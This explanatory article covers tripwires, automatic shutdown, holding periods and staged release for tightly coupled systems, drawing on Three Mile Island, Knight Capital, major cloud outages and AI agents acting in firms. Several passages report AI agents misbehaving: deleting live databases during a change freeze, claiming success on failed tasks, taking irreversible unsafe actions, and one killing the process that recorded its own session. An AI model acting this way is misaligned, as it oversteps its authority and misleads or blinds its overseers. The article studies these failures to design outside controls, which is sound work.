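# Tripwires, automatic shutdown and rollback for tightly coupled automated systems in firms

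## What a tripwire is, and why tight coupling calls for one

A tripwire is a safeguard that monitors an automated process and intervenes without waiting for a person. It consists of a signal, a threshold, and an action that is triggered when the signal crosses the threshold. The action may stop, slow or reverse the process. Power stations and stock exchanges have used tripwires for decades. Firms now have reason to use them in office work too, because AI agents (AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction) do jobs in seconds that used to take clerks days.

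In a hypothetical firm whose AI agents issue refunds to customers, the signal could be the number of refunds per minute, the threshold a rate well above that of the busiest normal day, and the action a hold on all further payments. Engineers call the threshold a setpoint and the tripwire's activation a trip. A spurious trip occurs when a rush of legitimate returns, such as after a holiday sale, triggers the hold, and a missed trip occurs when many faulty refunds go out without triggering it.

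Several other safeguards do part of the same work, and people often mix up the names.

| Device | What it does | Example at the refund firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Tells a person that something is wrong and leaves the response to them | A message tells the duty manager that refunds are running high |
| Interlock | Blocks a step until a condition holds | No refund goes out unless it matches a recorded payment |
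| Circuit breaker | Cuts a connection or pauses an activity, and lets it resume once conditions are met | Refunds pause, then restart when a sample of them passes a check |
| Kill switch | Halts a process outright, at the hand of a person or of software | The manager cuts the agents' access to the payment system |
| Rollback | Returns a system to an earlier recorded state | The firm restores its customer accounts from the copy made before the fault |

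A circuit breaker is one kind of tripwire. A tripwire can set off a kill switch or a rollback. An alarm on its own is not a tripwire, because nothing happens until somebody responds.

Even a very short pause can be worth having. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes, a built-in rule on the Globex exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, quoted in the BBC's *High-frequency trading and the $440m mistake*, says that was long enough for human traders to glance at the news, see no catastrophe and start buying.

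A tripwire has to work from outside the system it stops, so an instruction to an AI agent does not count as one either, however firmly it is worded. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly documented failures of AI systems in use. In one, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on all changes. The freeze had reached the agent as text, through the same channel as its other instructions, and an agent weighs a prohibition of that kind against those other instructions.

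AI companies also use "tripwire" for a level of model capability that triggers new safeguards, which is a different use of the word.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The usual account of which processes need this kind of protection comes from sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which sorts systems along two dimensions.

An Ohio University course review of *Normal Accidents* lists four marks of a tightly coupled system: its steps cannot wait, they come in a fixed order, only one route leads to the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or people. A fault in one step therefore reaches the next before anyone can intervene. People running a loosely coupled system can often improvise a response, but a tightly coupled system survives only the failures its designers provided for. This is the basic case for a tripwire, because there will be no time to devise a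 response once something fails.

Perrow's other dimension is interactive complexity, the tendency of parts to affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Shared components, feedback loops and indirect readings increase it. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* contrasts an assembly line, where a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another.

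The two dimensions make a grid with four corners. For each corner, the table gives one of Perrow's examples and a business process. The placement of algorithmic trading follows *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022), which draws on 189 interviews with market participants. The other three business processes are illustrations.

| Interactions | Coupling | Perrow's example | Business process | Why it belongs there |
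| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Loose | Post office | Paper expense claims | Few steps, and a claim can sit in a tray for a week |
| Linear | Tight | Dam | Overnight payroll run | A fault is easy to understand but hard to hold back before the bank's deadline |
| Complex | Loose | Research and development firm | Developing a new product | Design, price and supply affect one another in surprising ways, but the launch can slip |
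| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plant | Algorithmic trading | Programs react to one another's orders faster than traders can follow |

A process can move on this grid. Perrow's entry describes air traffic control as more tightly coupled in its early days, before separation rules and narrow routes put slack between aircraft. Automation can have the opposite effect. A refund desk with clerks and a day's backlog is near the expense claims on the grid. If agents are connected directly to the payment, stock and fraud-checking systems, the desk moves toward the corner with the trading firms.

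Perrow's thesis concerns that last corner. Nothing people build is perfect, so small failures are always occurring somewhere. In a complex system, two or more of them will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, dispute this, arguing that good organisation can prevent such accidents. Perrow also did not think that most accidents were of this type. According to the entry, far more come from the preventable failure of a single component, and Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* all resulted from large, avoidable mistakes.

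### Three Mile Island

The accident that set Perrow thinking began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's tripwire worked, which makes the accident a useful case for anyone designing a tripwire.

The pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Those generators drive the turbine and carry heat away from the reactor. Within two seconds the turbine shut itself down. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, still without human action, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction.

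The core still needed cooling because radioactive material left over from fission kept giving off heat, at first about 6 per cent of the heat of normal running. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves kept their water out of the steam generators for the first eight minutes. Meanwhile the relief valve, which should have shut again after 13 seconds, stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve lost the power that held it open, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for two hours and 22 minutes.

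A second automatic safeguard then came on, and the operators overrode it. Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure pumps began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. The operators judged by the water level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. That level was rising, partly because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water out of it and into the tank. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so they turned one pump off and cut the other to a fraction of its flow. The top of the core came uncovered, overheated and partly melted, though the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

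Perrow counted four failures in this sequence. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

The lesson for a tripwire's designer is that stopping a process does not necessarily make it safe. Engineers say a process is in a safe state when it can be left without doing further harm. A reactor is not yet in a safe state when its chain reaction has stopped. The refund firm is not in a safe state when its agents halt if a batch of wrong payments has already gone to the bank and will settle unless someone recalls it.

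Three Mile Island also supports an objection to tripwires. Perrow argued that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and so, in the words of Princeton University Press' summary of *Normal Accidents*, "may help create new categories of accidents". A tripwire is an extra safeguard, so his argument may apply to it too.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow's conclusion is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (backup parts). Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, loosen its coupling or fit interlocks, and several of these measures make a system less complex. Protection also doesn't require a full list of causes. A ship carries lifeboats even though nobody has predicted every way it might sink, and a tripwire can likewise respond to a harmful pattern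 whatever caused it. But Dulac and colleagues rank protection systems, which include tripwires, among the least effective and most costly ways to make a design safe. A firm should therefore first ask whether it can loosen the coupling, then fit tripwires where tight coupling remains.

In a complex system, a tripwire should look for hazards, meaning states of the whole system that tend to lead to a loss, such as money leaving faster than goods come back. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies system safety engineering to AI, stresses that many accidents happen while every part works as intended. A safeguard that trips only when a component reports a fault will miss those accidents.

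### What AI agents change

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's grid. They judged it highly complex, because no one can tell by inspecting a large model how it will handle an unfamiliar input. They did not yet judge it tightly coupled, because few systems at the time fed one model's output into another, but they expected that to change. They also added two properties to Perrow's, that AI is easy for anyone to obtain and that it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to some level of accuracy. They suggested keeping the coupling loose by requiring a confirmation screen before an AI system acts.

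Their view of coupling predates the spread of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe firms in which one agent assigns work to others across departments, and agents that detect and repair network outages by themselves. Not every use of AI has the combination of complex interactions and tight coupling that Perrow considered dangerous. An agent that drafts letters for a person to send, for example, is very loosely coupled. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, applying the theory to a particular deployment requires describing the interactions in it.

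Where agents do act directly, four things change, most obviously speed. Wang and colleagues record a case in which a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, and every backup stored with it, in roughly nine seconds. They found 60 incidents in which the failure was visible but there was no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the agent was working largely on its own. Those counts come from publicly reported cases, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. A confirmation screen helps only while a person can read requests as fast as the agent makes them, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a stream of approval requests start to approve by reflex.

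Shared mistakes matter as much as speed. A hundred copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to misread the same kind of request in the same way at the same time, whereas a hundred clerks would make different mistakes, most of which would stay small. Switching to a different model helps less than one might hope, because different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, while random picking among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any such excess depends on the baseline chosen, and random picking is only one baseline. Whatever the baseline, a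 second model that checks the first will tend to miss some of the same errors.

Agents also pass mistakes to one another. Reid and colleagues retell an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share files and a chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls this "strong coupling" and attributes it to agents that rely on one another even when the others' actions do harm. It is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, and no one could have seen it from a single agent's log.

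For tripwire design, the most important change is that an agent's failed work often looks like good work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on everyday app tasks, using the state of a database to determine whether each task was done. Among agents that announce when they have finished, 75.8 per cent of failures came with a claim of success. On long programming projects, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52 per cent of the steps they failed and 73 per cent of the steps they passed. Such a report is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure. If half of all steps succeed, a report of this kind raises the chance that a given step succeeded from 50 to about 58 per cent.

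An agent can complete its task and still cause damage that the result doesn't show. The safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and the agents took 97 per cent of them without acknowledging any risk. One agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and the task still counted as solved. A tripwire at the refund firm should therefore respond to the payments themselves, and never to the agents' reports of their progress.

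## Working out how much time there is to stop

Before choosing a signal or a threshold, a designer needs to know how long a fault can run before its damage becomes permanent. This is the time to harm. It starts when the fault starts and ends when nobody can prevent or undo the damage any more. The firm's own response has four parts: detecting the fault, deciding what to do, acting, and waiting for the process to settle into a safe state. The response is fast enough if

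time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to settle < time to harm

To find how much time there is to stop, the designer draws the steps from the fault to the loss and marks the point at which each effect becomes irreversible. The designer has to measure how long stopping takes, because people are poor at guessing how long they will take to respond to something they have never seen.

### The refund firm's figures

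In normal running, the hypothetical firm's agents issue 20 refunds a minute, averaging $40. The firm can recall a refund from the bank for 30 minutes, after which it is final. Then a fault raises the rate to 200 a minute. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the rate jumps all at once and that every refund issued during the fault is wrong. (In practice about one in ten would be genuine.)

| Effect of one wrong refund | When it happens | Can the firm undo it? |
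| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent approves the refund | At once | Yes, by cancelling it |
| The customer gets a confirmation e-mail | Within seconds | No, though it can send a correction |
| The bank receives the payment instruction | Within a minute | Yes, by recalling it |
| The payment becomes final | After 30 minutes | No, it can only ask the customer for the money |

The chain has two irreversible points, one for the e-mails and one for the money. No stop can be quick enough to catch the first e-mail, so the firm must either accept some embarrassing corrections or hold the e-mails back. The time to harm for the money is 30 minutes.

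Now for the response. The timings below are invented, but a firm could measure its own in a drill.

| Part of the response | People alone | Automatic trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 20 minutes, until the duty manager next looks at the figures | 1 minute, when the first full minute's count comes in |
| Decide | 15 minutes, while staff check whether the rush is genuine | None |
| Act | 5 minutes, to cut the agents' access and order a recall | A few seconds |
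| Settle | 5 minutes, for the bank to process the recall | 5 minutes |
| Total | 45 minutes | About 6 minutes |

When the recall takes effect at minute 45, the 3,000 refunds issued in the first 15 minutes, worth $120,000, are already final. If a tripwire stops the agents after one minute, only 200 refunds have gone out, and the firm can recall all of them with more than 20 minutes to spare.

Each minute of response beyond the thirtieth costs another 200 refunds, so for a response of T minutes, where T is more than 30,

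loss = $8,000 × (T − 30)

A firm that could absorb a loss of $40,000 would therefore have 35 minutes instead of 30. The deadline comes from the bank's 30-minute window, so faster agents do not shorten it, but they do increase the cost of missing it. If the fault had produced 2,000 refunds a minute, the same 45-minute response would have cost $1.2 million.

### Process safety time

Engineers in the chemical industry have made this comparison for decades, and they have found that it is easy to start timing from the wrong point. Their main standard for automatic shutdown systems, IEC 61511, uses the term "process safety time". Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) defines this as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. It depends only on the process, so a faster sensor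 does not lengthen it.

A broader standard, IEC 61508, ends the period earlier, at "the time by which action has to be completed", as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. Time to harm ends at the same point. The difference matters whenever damage becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible. If a refund becomes final at minute 30, the deadline for stopping it is minute 30, even though the loss may not show up until the accounts close at the end of the month.

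The start of the period causes more trouble. Ed Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, explained why in a January 2025 Kenexis podcast, using the example of a chemical reactor that loses its cooling pump. The process safety time starts when the pump fails, but the coolant keeps flowing for a while under its own momentum. The reactor then warms through its normal range and into an abnormal one before it reaches the temperature at which the trip acts, and the heat still has to soak through the metal sleeve around the thermometer. The shutdown system cannot act during any of this time, which may last minutes. Marszal said that the committee planned to write its requirement around a shorter period, the "maximum equipment response time", which starts only when the sensor can trigger the trip.

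The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a trade magazine for refiners, also divides process safety time into the time taken to reach the trip point and the time left for the trip to work.

With the refund fault, the first part lasts only a minute because the rate jumps at once, but it can last much longer when a fault builds slowly. Suppose the rate starts at 20 refunds a minute and rises by two every minute, and the trip acts at 200. The trip then acts after 90 minutes, when all the excess refunds from the first 60 minutes, about 3,600 refunds or $144,000, are already final. So the slow fault with a working tripwire costs more than the sudden fault did without one. A designer should work out the time for both a gradual and an abrupt version of each fault.

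Once a firm knows the usable time, it has to divide that time among the parts of the trip. Marszal's firm starts from a standard ten seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic that decides, and eight for the valve, since valves close at roughly an inch a second. A 30-inch valve takes about 30 seconds, so the engineers have to check that the process can wait 32 seconds. Marszal divides the total because a valve supplier can't use a figure for the whole system. In an office, the parts would be the query that counts refunds, the rule that compares the count with the threshold, and the payment gateway that applies the hold. Each part probably belongs to a different team, and each team needs its own time limit.

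How much margin to leave is a matter of judgement. A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, calls the rule somewhat arbitrary and says the margin is there because equipment slows down as it ages. A margin of half allows for a response time that grows by 10 per cent of its original value each year for ten years, which is about right for a valve in a dirty pipe but far too generous for an electrical switch. Dearden proposes requiring that the response times of the sensor, logic and valve, each as slow as it will be at the end of its service, add up to less than the time available after allowing for error in the trip setting.

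The same reasoning applies to software. Queries slow down as tables grow, and a bank may change how it handles payment recalls. People's response times vary far more than either. For the comparison, the firm should use a slow response time, from a night shift or a holiday weekend, and measure it again from time to time.

### Finding the dangerous paths

The refund chain was easy to draw because the fault was given, but in a real process the designer has to find the faults first. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. It suits tightly coupled processes because it covers dangerous interactions as well as broken parts.

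The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They word each hazard as a state of the whole system rather than as a cause such as "the agent misread the policy". Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the process and what information comes back. Then they ask how each command could do harm. Finally, they write scenarios to explain why that might happen.

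The third step is the one that concerns time. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and all four apply to the refund firm's command to hold all payments. Nobody may give the command, so the refunds keep going out. Somebody may give it during a genuine holiday rush, so customers go unpaid. It may come after the first refunds are final. Or the manager may lift it before anyone has fixed the fault.

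The handbook's example of a late command is an aircraft whose automatic brakes come on "too late (>TBD seconds) after touchdown". TBD means "to be determined", and the time comparison gives the missing number. At the refund firm, the bank needs five minutes to process a recall, so a recall order is too late if it goes out more than 25 minutes after the first wrong refund.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to AI agents that do office work. They list everyone the agent's work affects and what each of them values, then define a loss for each value. In their example, an agent resolves calendar clashes and e-mails the people concerned. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and e-mails a colleague the reason. No attacker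 is involved, and the calendar and e-mail tools both work properly.

To prevent the loss of privacy, the researchers derived the rule that no e-mail may contain details that should be kept from its recipient. Software outside the agent would check every action against such rules before the action runs. So far they have tried the idea only in a formal model, where a program searched for sequences of steps that broke the rule and found none once the checks were in place. The model assumes that somebody has labelled the private details correctly.

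The calendar case shows the limit of what a tripwire can do. The damage is complete as soon as the e-mail arrives, so the time to harm is zero. Only a check before the e-mail was sent could have prevented it, though a tripwire could stop the agent from sending another one like it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because no automatic control stopped a faulty program and its staff could not work out what to stop. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

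The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. To switch the new code on, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight of the router's servers. From 27 July a technician copied it to the servers in stages, but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

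The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff messages that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm therefore had evidence of the fault for almost an hour and a half before it lost anything.

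When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, and kept sending small orders for custom
orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the fills, but the router never received that information, so in STPA terms the control structure lacked a feedback path.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders, which broke the SEC's market access rule. The screen staff used to watch the position showed no limits and raised no alarms, so they had to remember each limit. It also lagged and showed wrong figures under heavy trading. The account collected trades from several sources, so nobody could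 quickly tell where they were coming from.

Knight spent almost all of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The router kept trading while technology staff looked for the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing a recent change is a normal response to a fault, but the previous version contained Power Peg. The flag now activated that old function on those servers too, and the router sent even more orders.

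By the time Knight stopped the router, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

Nearly all of Knight Capital's trades were final once made, because exchanges cancel trades only when the price is clearly wrong. Under the rules then in force, that meant at least 10 per cent away from a reference price for shares costing up to $25, and 3 per cent for those above $50. The New York exchange cancelled trades in just six stocks, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, defended the decision not to cancel more, and saw no good reason to make the rest of the market share the cost of Knight's mistake.

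Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion in total over 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second.

The calculation assumes that the account started the day empty, that all the unwanted shares went into it and that they piled up at a steady rate. The last assumption is certainly wrong, because removing the new code partway through made the shares pile up faster. But even if the rate at the opening was only a hundredth of the average, the account still passed its limit in less than a minute and a half.

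Knight lost about 7 cents for every dollar of unwanted shares. At that ratio, it would have lost about $140,000 if a tripwire had stopped trading at the $2 million limit, and about $1.8 million if the tripwire had acted ten seconds late. If a person had cut the connection after ten minutes, which would have been quick that morning, Knight would have avoided most of the loss but still lost around $100 million. For comparison, The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) puts the firm's revenue for the previous quarter at $289 million.

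Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had a shutdown for certain strategies that passed their profit-and-loss limits. In October 2011, another desk lost nearly $7.5 million because it kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday. Knight changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices as soon as a trade went through, but did not check which of its other systems could lose money as quickly.

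### When a person is fast enough

In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects nuclear plants, by default, to have automatic protection against any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. Where a plant relies on its operators, it has to show that the time available is longer than the time they need to detect the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out. Engineers get the time available from a model of the fault, and the time needed from task analysis, simulation or watching people do the job.

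ONR accepts that the 30-minute figure may mean little at simpler sites, where few things can go wrong and diagnosis is easy, provided the site's operator argues the case. Nuclear regulators also differ on when to start counting. ONR counts from when staff have an indication of the problem, while the association of Western European regulators counts from the fault itself. Counting from the fault is safer for a firm, because staff can miss an indication. Knight's 97 e-mails were an indication of a sort, but nobody saw them.

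Where a plant relies on people, the International Atomic Energy Agency also requires its designers to assess how an operator might make things worse through a wrong diagnosis, as happened at Knight. Extra time helps only if people use it to reach the right diagnosis.

If a single effect is both immediately irreversible and too serious to accept, the firm has to check the action before it happens, because no stop will be in time. If each effect is small, as with Knight's trades, the time to harm lasts until their total exceeds what the firm can bear. A person may then be responsible for the stop only if the slowest complete human response the firm has measured in realistic drills is shorter than the time to harm, with a margin. Otherwise the stop must be automatic. When the time to harm is under half an hour, the firm should start by assuming the stop must be automatic, and anyone who wants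 to rely on a person should have to produce the drill results.

The refund firm is a borderline case. If it installs an alarm that reaches the duty manager after one minute, detection falls from 20 minutes to one and the whole response from 45 minutes to 26. In theory, the manager can then recall every refund with four minutes to spare. But if the manager takes ten minutes longer than usual, the refunds from the first six minutes are final and the firm loses $48,000, plus $8,000 for every further minute of delay. An automatic hold after one minute would limit the loss to $8,000 even if nobody recalled any refunds, because only 200 would have gone out.

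## Loosening the coupling before adding a tripwire

A tripwire has to act before a fault causes harm, and a firm can often give it more time to do so. If the firm adds an hour between an agent approving a payment and the payment becoming final, the tripwire and the people behind it have an extra hour to act. Slack like this also helps against faults that nobody thought to set a tripwire for, so it comes first in the design. But it always has drawbacks, which need to be assessed as carefully as the benefits.

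### Holding periods, queues and caps

Suppose the refund firm holds each approved refund in a queue for 60 minutes before sending it to the bank. The bank's 30-minute recall window starts only when the refund leaves the queue, so the time to harm rises from 30 minutes to 90.

| | No hold | 60-minute hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from the sudden fault if people alone respond, in 45 minutes | $120,000 | Nothing |
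| Loss from the slow fault, with a trip at 200 refunds a minute | $144,000 | Almost nothing |
| Refunds waiting in the firm's queue at a normal moment | None | 1,200, worth $48,000 |
| Extra wait for every customer | None | One hour |

After the sudden fault, staff could cancel the wrong refunds without the bank's help. All 8,000 of them, worth $320,000, would still be in the firm's own queue when staff cut the agents' access after 40 minutes.

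The hold makes every customer with a genuine claim wait an hour longer. An hour's interest on $40 is a tiny fraction of a cent, so the main problems are calls from people asking where their money is and hardship for the few who need it that evening. The firm could let staff release single refunds early. Exempting all small refunds would be riskier, because a fault that issued thousands of them would bypass the hold. The hold is useless if nobody checks the queue, because the wrong refunds will still go out.

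Queues can also keep work from being lost during an outage. On 12 November 2026 a fault in Microsoft's gateway servers cut many customers off from their e-mail for almost 24 hours. Messages waited in queues, and Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. It found that no business messages were permanently lost, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes how the waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back online, so a firm has to empty a long queue slowly.

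A cap limits the damage a fault can do per minute, without requiring any judgement about whether something is wrong. If the refund firm allowed at most 40 refunds a minute, twice its normal rate, it would lose $24,000 during the 45-minute response instead of $120,000. However, genuine refunds would be delayed whenever customers claimed more than 40 a minute. A cap on the value of each refund guards against a different fault, such as a misplaced decimal point. It would not stop 200 wrong refunds of $40 each, so the firm needs both caps.

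### Three changes that reached everything at once

Staged release adds slack when a firm changes the system itself. The firm releases a change to a small group of machines or customers, watches for trouble, and only then extends it to more. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released software this way, but each had a worldwide outage because it sent configuration, the data that controls how software behaves, to everyone at once.

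CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' computers a small file of rules for spotting attacks. One rule referred to a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By Microsoft's count, the file had affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Ten days after the release, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

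CrowdStrike released new versions of its software first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Rule files skipped those steps. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on a stress test from March, an automatic checker that turned out to have a bug, and the success of four earlier files of the same type.

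Google Cloud, which rents out computing, uses a program called Service Control to check each customer request. According to Google's own incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google began adding new code to the program, region by region, on 29 May 2025. The new code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy data, and none turned up during the release, so a flaw in the code went unnoticed. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. GitLab, a customer that hosts software projects, had disrupted service for two hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review*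 (2025).

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out bots. Every few minutes it sends all its machines a new file listing the traits its bot detector examines. On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The software had room for 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so in use, but it crashed when a file went over the limit. A cap needs a harmless response when something exceeds it. Cloudflare (2025) dates the first errors for customers to 11:28 UTC. Engineers put back an older file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

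Staging a change is of little use if its effects can still reach everyone. Cloudflare had been updating the database gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The query that built the file sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old part, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack.

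All three companies responded by slowing the release of configuration changes. CrowdStrike now sends rule files to a test group, then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. Google promised to copy global data in steps, with time to detect problems, and to keep changes to critical programs switched off by default when it ships them. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, when another instant configuration change took down 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. It then built a tool called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in steps and reverses them if the network's health gets worse. Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that the work was complete.

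### What staged release catches and what it misses

Gradual change limited the damage in another Cloudflare outage, on 20 February 2026. A new clean-up program was supposed to remove internet address blocks that customers no longer wanted on the network, but a faulty query made it start removing all 4,306 blocks that customers had brought with them. Because it removed them gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100, or a quarter, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The program was itself part of Cloudflare's effort to make changes safer (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

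Staged release didn't prevent Microsoft's e-mail outage. Microsoft had released the defective update in stages over several weeks, starting in July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that the update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. It failed only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft (2026) considers even that combination normal for a system without the defect. A staged release reveals only the faults that occur under the conditions at each stage, which is largely why Google's flawed code had also passed its staged release.

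The trial stage also has to last long enough to reveal a fault. If new instructions make the refund agents get one refund in 100 wrong, the chance of seeing no wrong refund in n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 300 attempts. At one refund a minute, a twentieth of the firm's normal traffic, the stage must last about five hours. For a fault that affects one refund in 1,000, it must last about 50 hours. Both figures assume that somebody would recognise a wrong refund on seeing it.

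### Compartments, fallbacks and permissions

A firm can also divide a process into compartments that fail separately. Cloudflare runs customers' programs on a service called Workers, and it keeps separate copies of that service for different groups of customers. It releases changes first to a copy that serves only non-paying customers. The refund firm could give each country's agents a separate payment account with its own spending limit.

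Compartments need spare capacity. On 20 October 2026 a power failure shut down one of the three zones in Google's UK region. Work moved to the other two and overloaded them, and some services there also depended on control software in the failed zone. The disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). If one of three equally busy zones fails, each of the others takes on 50% more work, so none can normally run above two-thirds of its capacity, and keeping a third of the machines idle is expensive.

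Compartments that share a part can all fail together. On 27 February 2026 Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that served all its Gemini AI models on Vertex AI, its service for businesses. Errors rose on all of them, and the disruption lasted almost two hours, so switching from one Gemini model to another would not have been a dependable backup. The refund firm's country groups would share the mistakes of their common model, but their separate spending limits would still contain the loss.

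When a new configuration is faulty, the simplest fallback is to keep using the last version known to work. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale". If its software can't read a new bot file, it now keeps the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets traffic through without the check. The refund firm should also fall back on its last working refund policy, but if there isn't one, its agents should hold payments, because a late refund does less harm than a wrong one.

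This fallback works only when the software can detect that the new data is bad. The November file caused no crash on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which instead gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away real people. The previous version can also be faulty. Knight Capital went back to code that still contained Power Peg.

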